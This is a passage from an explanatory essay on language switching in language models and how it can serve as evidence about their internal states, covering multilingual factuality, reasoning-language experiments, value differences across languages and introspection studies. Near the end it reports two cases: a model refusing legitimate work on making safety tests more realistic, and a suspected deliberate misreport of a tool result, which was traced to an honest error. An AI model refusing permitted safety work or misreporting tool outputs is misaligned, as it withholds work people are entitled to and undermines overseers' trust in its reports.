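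Lu and Eickhoff then added vectors to the activations to correct both problems. Together, the two interventions raised recall by more than 35 percent in the language where the model had done worst. This is one of the few cases in which researchers have traced a difference in answers to a process inside the model and reduced it by altering that process. *PolyFact* (2026) likewise summarises research of this kind as showing that models often have the knowledge but fail to map the question into shared representations or to turn the concept into words of the target language.

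In *Language Models' Factuality Depends on the Language of Inquiry*, Aggarwal, Tanmay and colleagues (2025) tested models on 10,000 facts about countries in 13 languages and found that a model often gets a fact right in one language and wrong in another. The model may have learned the fact mostly from texts in one language and linked it too closely to that language's words. Or it may represent the fact in a form shared across languages but retrieve it badly, or retrieve it correctly and then choose the wrong word. Tests that look only at the answers cannot distinguish between these failures.

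Sometimes a model has several answers available, and the language influences which one it gives. In *Inference-Time Steering for Cross-Lingual Factual Consistency in LLMs* (2026), researchers steered a model's hidden states and changed which answer it preferred. They concluded that inconsistency between languages is "at least partly a selection problem". If so, asking a question in Chinese may change which of its learned answers the model favours without changing what it knows. The school-year question in Japanese, for which Llama-2's middle layers favoured September over April, could be an example.

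But the steering did not give the model a stable perspective matching the target language. The vector came from a fairly small set of factual contrasts, and it changed the model's preferences about those facts without reliably affecting broader cultural expectations. Simple cues in the prompt worked better for that. Steering too strongly at an unsuitable layer could also make the model invent things. The steering's limited effect counts somewhat against a single internal setting that changes facts, norms and outlook together, although a vector built from so few contrasts might have missed such a setting.

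### Reasoning text as a cause

In reasoning models, language can affect the answer more directly, because the model computes its final answer partly from the reasoning text. The language of the reasoning can therefore change the answer even if it reveals nothing about the internal state that produced the reasoning. Researchers can test for this effect by choosing the reasoning language themselves.

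In *When Models Reason in Your Language*, Qi, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested models on 370 questions in 11 languages, ranging from primary-school mathematics to difficult science questions and problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition. The models often did not reason in the language they were told to use. A 32-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's output almost always reasoned in English when told to use French, and mostly in Chinese when told to use Japanese.

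The researchers then started the models' reasoning with a sentence in the requested language that announced a switch to it. The models usually continued in that language but solved fewer problems. The table gives the AIME results for four of the six models, averaged over the languages.

| Model | Reasoning in the requested language | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled-R1, 7B | 48.5% → 90.7% | 17.4% → 8.3% |
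| Distilled-R1, 32B | 46.3% → 97.9% | 25.5% → 17.0% |
| Skywork-OR1, 7B | 27.6% → 84.1% | 31.2% → 17.2% |
| Skywork-OR1, 32B | 32.9% → 95.8% | 44.8% → 29.6% |

All six models also lost accuracy on the science questions. The only improvement was on primary-school mathematics, where the larger Distilled-R1 model rose from 70.2% to 71.7%. Reasoning in English worked better even for questions in other languages, so the loss does not come from a mismatch between the languages of question and reasoning. This finding is also consistent with the drop in accuracy when researchers blocked English tokens in QwQ-32B-Preview's solutions to Chinese problems.

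The answers in this benchmark are numbers or option letters, which look the same in every language. The models therefore can't have lost these points while translating the final answer, and the errors must come from the reasoning. But this does not require a different method of solving problems. Suppose that a solution needs 20 correct steps, and that a model gets each step right 95% of the time in English and 93% in Thai, perhaps because it sometimes expresses a step badly and then builds on the mistake. The chance of a correct solution is:

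English: 0.95²⁰ ≈ 36%

Thai: 0.93²⁰ ≈ 23%

A small difference in wording at each step has cut the success rate by about a third, roughly the drop seen in the larger Distilled-R1 model on AIME. The model's activations would differ in content, but only because its earlier text contained more mistakes.

The models may also have seen too little reasoning in most of these languages. Qi and colleagues further trained the 7-billion-parameter Distilled-R1 model on 100 or 250 solutions in Japanese, Thai or Telugu. Even 100 solutions made it more likely to reason in the requested language, but did not remove the loss of accuracy.

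### More varied answers

Accuracy is a poor measure for questions that have no single right answer. Xu and Zhang (2026), in *Language of Thought Shapes Output Diversity in Large Language Models*, studied how the language of a model's reasoning affects the variety of its answers to open-ended questions. They asked each question in English and began the reasoning with "Okay, the user is asking", either in English or translated into one of 14 other languages. After the reasoning, they added an English sentence that made the model give its final answer in English.

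For each question and reasoning language, they sampled 15 answers. A separate model grouped the answers that were equivalent, and the researchers divided the number of groups C by the number of answers M:

Distinct Score = C / M

On a benchmark of 100 questions, Qwen3-8B gave about 4.3 different answers out of 15 (28.6%) after reasoning in English. The average for the other languages was 5.4 (36.0%), and Hebrew reached 6.2 (41.3%). Across four models, reasoning in another language raised the average percentage of different answers by 5.3 to 7.7 points. The gains were smaller on a second benchmark, from 0.5 to 6.6 points. GPT-4o-mini's quality ratings fell by only 1 to 2 points out of 100 on the first benchmark.

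This is good evidence that the reasoning language affects what a model says. The researchers set the reasoning language and kept the question and final answer in English, so the result cannot come from differences in how two output languages express the same answer. But the effect depends on which language the model reasons in. Chinese reasoning raised Qwen3-8B's score by less than half a point and the other models' scores by about 3 points. A switch from English to Chinese, the kind that users noticed in o1, therefore made little difference here.

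Xu and Zhang also averaged Qwen3-8B's hidden states over all the reasoning tokens in each language and found that the languages occupied separate regions at every layer they examined. The farther a language was from English, the more varied the answers tended to be, with a correlation between 0.72 and 0.88 depending on the model. They interpret this as sampling from different regions of the model's "thinking space".

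The separation could arise even if the model represented the same ideas in each language. If activations consist of shared content plus a language offset, averages over Hebrew and English text will differ even when the content is identical. The distance from English may also reflect how well the model handles a language. A model with less training in Hebrew could spread probability over more continuations of a Hebrew sentence, and random sampling would then produce more varied reasoning. Raising the temperature has a similar effect. Mixing the reasoning languages at a temperature of 1 gave about as much variety as English reasoning at a temperature of 2.

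Xu and Zhang leave controlled interventions on the model to future work. A simpler test would be to translate the Hebrew reasoning into English before the model gives its answer. If the answers remained just as varied, the variety would come from the ideas in the reasoning. If the variety disappeared, the Hebrew text itself would be affecting the final step.

The researchers also gave models questions from the World Values Survey, an international survey of people's beliefs, and measured how widely the answers spread over the options. On a scale from 0 to 100, an 8-billion-parameter model derived from DeepSeek-R1 scored 52.3 when it reasoned in English and 73.3 when it used a different language for each answer. The result was less consistent than the researchers claim, since asking Qwen3-32B for novel answers in English gave a wider spread than mixing languages did (53.4 against 50.4). The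 score measures only this spread, so it cannot establish that a model has one set of values in Hebrew and another in English.

### Warmth in Hindi and rigor in Russian

Anthropic's *Claude’s values across models and languages*, published in July 2026, looked for differences in the values Claude expressed in ordinary use. The researchers sampled 309,815 conversations in which users had asked for something subjective, such as advice or feedback. They took about 5,000 for each combination of three Claude models and 20 languages. A Claude model then marked which of 339 values, such as encouragement, accuracy or caution, each reply expressed.

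The researchers reduced these labels to four axes by finding which values tend to appear together. One axis runs from warmth to rigor. The real axis gives different values different weights, but if each warm value counted +1 and each rigorous value −1, an encouraging, positive and accurate reply would score +1.

Claude's replies leaned most towards warmth in Hindi and Arabic, where they used polite language and humour and affirmed the user's ideas. They leaned most towards rigor in English and Russian, where they more often challenged assumptions, corrected details and asked for evidence. Claude was most deferential in Arabic and most cautious in English. It admitted errors most readily in Dutch, and in Indonesian it focused most on results. As Anthropic notes, a Hindi speaker and a Russian speaker who show Claude the same business plan could therefore end up with different opinions of the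 plan.

Hindi and Russian speakers may use Claude for different things, which could by itself make Claude's average warmth differ between the two languages. Suppose that 60% of the Hindi conversations and 30% of the Russian ones are about personal problems, and that Claude always scores 1 for warmth on those and 0 on the rest. The averages would be 0.6 and 0.3, although Claude treats the two languages identically. Comparing conversations of the same kind removes this difference, so Anthropic controlled for each conversation's task, its topic and the values that the user expressed.

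These controls account for the most obvious differences between users, but Anthropic acknowledges that replies may also depend on a user's age, profession or region, or on subtler features of tone and style. If Hindi speakers tend to write to Claude more warmly than Russian speakers in ways that the labels miss, Claude may just be matching their tone.

The labels are another possible source of error. The Decoder's *Claude responds with more warmth in Hindi and more rigor in Russian* reports that Claude Sonnet 4.6, one of the three models under study, assigned them. Anthropic checked for language bias by translating 800 conversations into eight languages but could not fully rule it out. The Decoder also notes that the four axes capture only about 15% of the variation between conversations that remains after the controls.

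Part of the difference may arise when the model puts its answer into words. Hindi has several words for "you" that differ in politeness, so a reply can sound more respectful without giving different advice. But correcting a detail or asking for evidence changes the content of a reply. Anthropic thinks the amount and type of training text may differ between languages. For example, if one language appears mostly in professional writing, Claude may have learned to be more formal in it. Training Claude to express consistent values may also work better in languages with plenty of text. Anthropic does not yet know which of these explanations is right.

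Of the three senses of "internal state", this evidence comes closest to a disposition, because it is about a tendency across thousands of conversations. But the tendency to reply more warmly in Hindi is already in the model's weights before a conversation begins. The study compared conversations in different languages and did not track a model as it switched, so it doesn't show whether Claude's replies would become warmer if it started writing Hindi unasked in the middle of an English conversation.

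A smaller comparison found much less variation. A writer for the magazine The Argument paid translators to put questions into French, Spanish, Arabic, Hindi and Chinese, and asked GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp each question three times per language. The repetition was useful because answers can vary considerably even within one language. The writer concluded that liberal values were remarkably consistent across the chatbots, and that the Sapir-Whorf hypothesis, the idea that language shapes thought, is probably false for AIs.

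This does not necessarily contradict Anthropic's result. Three answers per question are enough to show that a model supports a policy in French and opposes it in Arabic, but too few to detect a modest average difference in warmth. A model could give the same advice in every language and still be more encouraging in Hindi.

Neither comparison measured anything inside the models, so neither can show what caused the difference. To look for the cause, researchers could ask Claude in Russian for feedback on a business plan and swap the lens directions for "Russian" and "Hindi" in its activations, as was done with "Spanish" and "French". If the reply stayed in Russian but became warmer, Claude's internal representation of the language would be influencing its manner separately from the words it writes. If nothing changed, the warmth might depend on the Hindi text itself, or on information about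 the language that the swap does not change.

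## How much can an observer infer from a switch of language?

A switch of language can support a specific claim about a model's internal state, but it is usually weak evidence for a vague one. The strength of the evidence depends on how much more often the model switches when the supposed state is present than when it is absent, and someone who sees only the text rarely knows either rate. Asking the model to explain the switch adds little. Repeated runs, the model's activations and its training data provide better evidence.

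### One Russian reply, two hypotheses

Statisticians compare the two rates with a likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = P(switch if the state is present) / P(switch if the state is absent)

To update a belief, we multiply its odds by this ratio. A probability of 1%, for example, means odds of 1 to 99.

Suppose a user writes in English and the model replies in Russian. One observer thinks the model has entered a "different mode", but doesn't say what that mode does. Another thinks the model has inferred that the user speaks Russian. Before seeing the reply, each observer gave their own hypothesis a probability of 1%. The percentages in this example are illustrative.

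Suppose 1% of conversations have the different mode, and the model switches language in 50% of those and 5% of the rest. A switch is then 10 times as likely with the mode as without it, but seeing one raises the probability of the mode only to about 9%, because the mode is rare. Out of 100,000 conversations, the 1,000 with the mode produce 500 switches, while the other 99,000 produce 4,950. The hypothesis also gives no reason to expect Russian rather than any other language, so learning that the reply was in Russian leaves the ratio at 10.

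Now suppose the model replies in Russian in 5% of the conversations in which it has inferred that the user speaks Russian, and in 0.05% of the others. The ratio is 100, the odds become 100 to 99, and the probability rises to about 50%. The reply is therefore useful evidence for the inference about the user, although it is only weak evidence for the different mode. The mode leads to a switch ten times as often as the inference does, but in this example the model rarely answers an English message in Russian unless it has made the inference.

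The second observer would learn almost nothing from an English reply. The model usually answers in English even when it has inferred that the user speaks Russian, so the probability would fall only from 1% to about 0.95%. The result also depends on the starting probability. If the message gave some reason to suspect a Russian speaker, so the observer began at 10%, the same ratio of 100 would raise the probability to about 92%.

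Several switches in one conversation are not independent evidence. Once the text contains some Chinese, more Chinese becomes likely whatever caused the first switch, so later switches add much less. An observer who multiplied the odds by 10 for each of three switches would wrongly raise a probability of 1% to 91%.

### Why the ratio is low for dispositions

Every other cause of a switch makes switches more common when the supposed state is absent. If random sampling causes a switch in 2% of conversations, habits from training in another 2%, and faulty context in 1%, the model switches in about 5% of conversations without the state. Even if the state always caused a switch, a switch would then be only 20 times as likely with the state as without it. Seeing one would raise the probability that the model is in that state from, say, 1% to about 17%.

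Most dispositions would have much less effect than that. A value or a way of solving problems need not influence the choice of language. If the model switches in 5% of conversations whether or not it has the disposition, the ratio is 1 and the switch is no evidence of the disposition. Different internal states can also produce the same language. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 continued a Spanish passage in Spanish with or without the swap.

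An observer can infer more from a switch by making the hypothesis more specific. The claim that the model will switch to Korean on English messages translated from Korean is easy to test, because few other causes would produce that pattern. The claim that the model has a different mode fits almost any switch, so each switch is only weak evidence for it.

### Asking the model why it switched

The strength of the model's own explanation as evidence depends on a similar ratio, between how often the model would give that explanation if it were true and how often it would give it if it were false. By the time the user asks, the Russian reply is already in the conversation, and "I assumed you spoke Russian" is a natural guess for anyone who reads it. Suppose the model would say this 80% of the time when it is true and 60% when it is false. The ratio is then about 1.3, so an observer who thought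 the explanation had a 50% chance of being true should raise that only to 57%.

*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) sets four conditions for counting a model's description of its own state as introspection. First, the description must be accurate. Second, it must depend on the state, so that a different state would have led to a different description. Third, the state must influence the description through the model's activations, not through text the model has already written. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state, instead of just producing a word that the state makes likely. An explanation that the model works out from its own Russian reply may be accurate, but it fails the third condition and gives the user no information beyond the reply itself. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) similarly reserves "introspection"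 for self-reports that match the model's behaviour and arise from the process they describe.

Researchers can test such reports by altering a model's activations, because they then know what the model should report. Lindsey told Claude models that a researcher might inject a "thought" into their activations, and on some trials added a vector for a concept such as "dust". At the best layer and injection strength, Claude Opus 4.1 noticed the injection and named the concept in about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, it never reported one. A positive report from this model is therefore informative, but a denial is not, because the model misses most injections. When Lindsey asked only whether the model was experiencing anything unusual, 2 of 50 replies suggested that it had recognised the injected concept.

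Models seem to be better at noticing that something happened than at identifying what it was. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the experiment on two very large open models. Qwen3-235B reported an injection in up to 53.9% of its coherent replies, depending on the layer, but named the right concept in at most 13.9%. About three quarters of its 4,733 wrong guesses were "apple". Lederman and Mahowald conclude that the model detects that something is unusual and then fills in a common, concrete word. This gives reason to doubt a model's explanation of a language switch, because the explanation is a claim about what happened.

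Models also have trouble telling whether a disturbance came from an injection or from the prompt. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) added trials in which only the prompt pushed the model towards a concept. Four open models often classified these trials as injections, even when told to distinguish the two. A model with this weakness could not reliably tell a user whether it switched languages because of an inference about the user or because of faulty text in the chat, the cause Cursor suspected.

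*Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (Ferrara, 2026) reports the largest negative result, from tests of eight open models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters. In each run, Ferrara either altered one part of a model's computation or left it all unaltered, and asked the model whether anything had changed. The score is the probability that a model's answer indicates a change more strongly on an altered run than on an unaltered one, with ties counting as half. The models scored 0.5007 over 11,216 pairs of runs, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

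The activations nevertheless contained information about the alterations. In the two models for which Ferrara had calibrated the strength of the alterations, a simple probe detected them with 95.8% and 75.0% accuracy. A model that Ferrara trained to report such alterations classified all 200 test runs correctly. One untrained model always gave the same yes-or-no answer, but its expressed confidence was lower on altered runs, and detection based on this confidence alone scored 0.647. Ferrara concludes that the failure occurs between the activations and the verbal report. These models are small, so the result does not contradict the partial successes in Opus 4.1 and Qwen3-235B.

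Some of the failure may also come from how researchers ask. In *Latent Introspection* (Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues, 2026), a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model normally denied injections. When the prompt included a document arguing that AI introspection is possible, detection rose from 0.3% to 39.9%, while false alarms increased by only 0.6%. This is evidence against the unqualified claim in *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) that language models lack access to the processes that generate their outputs. But it also means a user who casually asks "why did you do that?" may get a denial that has little to do with what happened. None of these experiments tested explanations of a language switch, so they show only how little we can assume about such explanations.

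An explanation can still suggest what to look for. Claude Opus 4.6 refused to help build a tool that would make safety tests look more realistic, claiming that the tool would undermine safety evaluations. Anthropic suspected that this excuse was false, since more realistic tests would improve those evaluations. But features for harmful and deceptive requests were active on the user's message before the refusal began, and the researchers found no further signs of concealment in the reply. This evidence supported the simpler explanation that the model had mistaken the request for a harmful one.

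### Better tests, from weakest to strongest

The simplest test is to run the same prompt many times. If the model replies in Russian in 95 of 100 runs, the switch was not a single unlucky draw. If it does so only once, the switch may have been chance, as when the same activations allow the next word to be English or Chinese. If the true rate is 1%, 100 runs have a 37% chance of including no switch, and about 300 runs are needed for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. Resampling cannot identify the cause of a consistent switch, because a habit from instruction tuning would also recur in every run.

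Comparing translated prompts can rule out differences in topic or in what the model knows about the user. To test whether a model gives different advice in Hindi and Russian, an observer can submit the same business plan in both languages, with the same details about the user and as similar a tone as possible. To investigate a Russian reply to an English message, the observer could collect English messages on the same subject, some written by native English speakers and some translated from Russian or Korean. If only the translations trigger a switch, each into its original language, then the subject alone cannot be the cause.

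Neither of these tests shows what the model represented. To find that out, researchers have to read the activations before the first foreign token, to rule out that the represented language changed only because of the switch. They should use more than one probe, given the disagreements Bayazit and colleagues found. Agreement is most informative when the probes are unlikely to share an error, as with the feature and the activation oracle that both indicated Russian in Opus 4.6.

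Even an accurate reading can mislead if researchers ignore its timing. In another case from the Opus 4.6 system card, a code tool returned 492 but the model reported 491. Anthropic suspected that the model had misreported the result on purpose because features related to deception were active. When the researchers traced what had influenced the answer, they found that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool and had relied on that earlier result. The deception features were active on the tokens after the answer, which is consistent with the model registering the discrepancy once it had written the answer. A "Russian" reading that appears only after the first Russian word would be equally weak evidence about the cause of a switch.

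Researchers also need to count the conversations where the representation is present but the model does not switch, a figure that Anthropic did not report for Opus 4.6. Suppose a probe indicates a Russian speaker in 1,000 of 100,000 English conversations. If 50 of these receive Russian replies, along with 50 of the other 99,000, the likelihood ratio is about 100. If the numbers are 1 and 99 instead, the model replies in Russian at the same rate in both groups and the ratio is 1. This count gives observers measured rates instead of guesses, and it can rule out a representation that is just as common without a switch. It does not establish that the representation causes the Russian reply, because unusual phrasing in the message might separately produce both.

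An intervention can rule out that the representation merely accompanies the switch. Šekrst and Geld prefer interventions to readable explanations because the model's behaviour after an intervention can contradict the researchers' interpretation. In their example, researchers asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for the capital of the state that contains Dallas. A feature for Texas was active before the model answered "Austin", and when the researchers replaced it with one for California, the answer became "Sacramento". In the Russian case, anyone who edits the represented native language should also try a random change that disturbs the model equally, because any disturbance of that size might affect the output language. Ferrara's method includes this control.

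A successful intervention still leaves some doubt about what the state is. Šekrst and Geld make this point about the experiment in which researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" and Claude chose more odd numbers. The added vector may have worked like an extra sentence in the prompt, so the result does not show that the altered state was a belief. Similarly, if changing "Russian" to "Korean" produced a Korean reply, the state might be a belief about the user or only an expectation about the reply's language.

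The training data can show why the model connects the state with the switch. A model might answer in Russian because it has learned a general habit of adapting to users, or because its training data paired translated prompts with untranslated replies. Finding such pairs, as Anthropic did, makes the second explanation more likely but doesn't rule out the first. To test this, the developers would have to retrain the model without the faulty pairs and change nothing else. If the switches stopped, a general habit learned from the rest of the data would not be enough to cause them. This would be the strongest test because it removes the suspected cause, but it is expensive and only the developers can run it.
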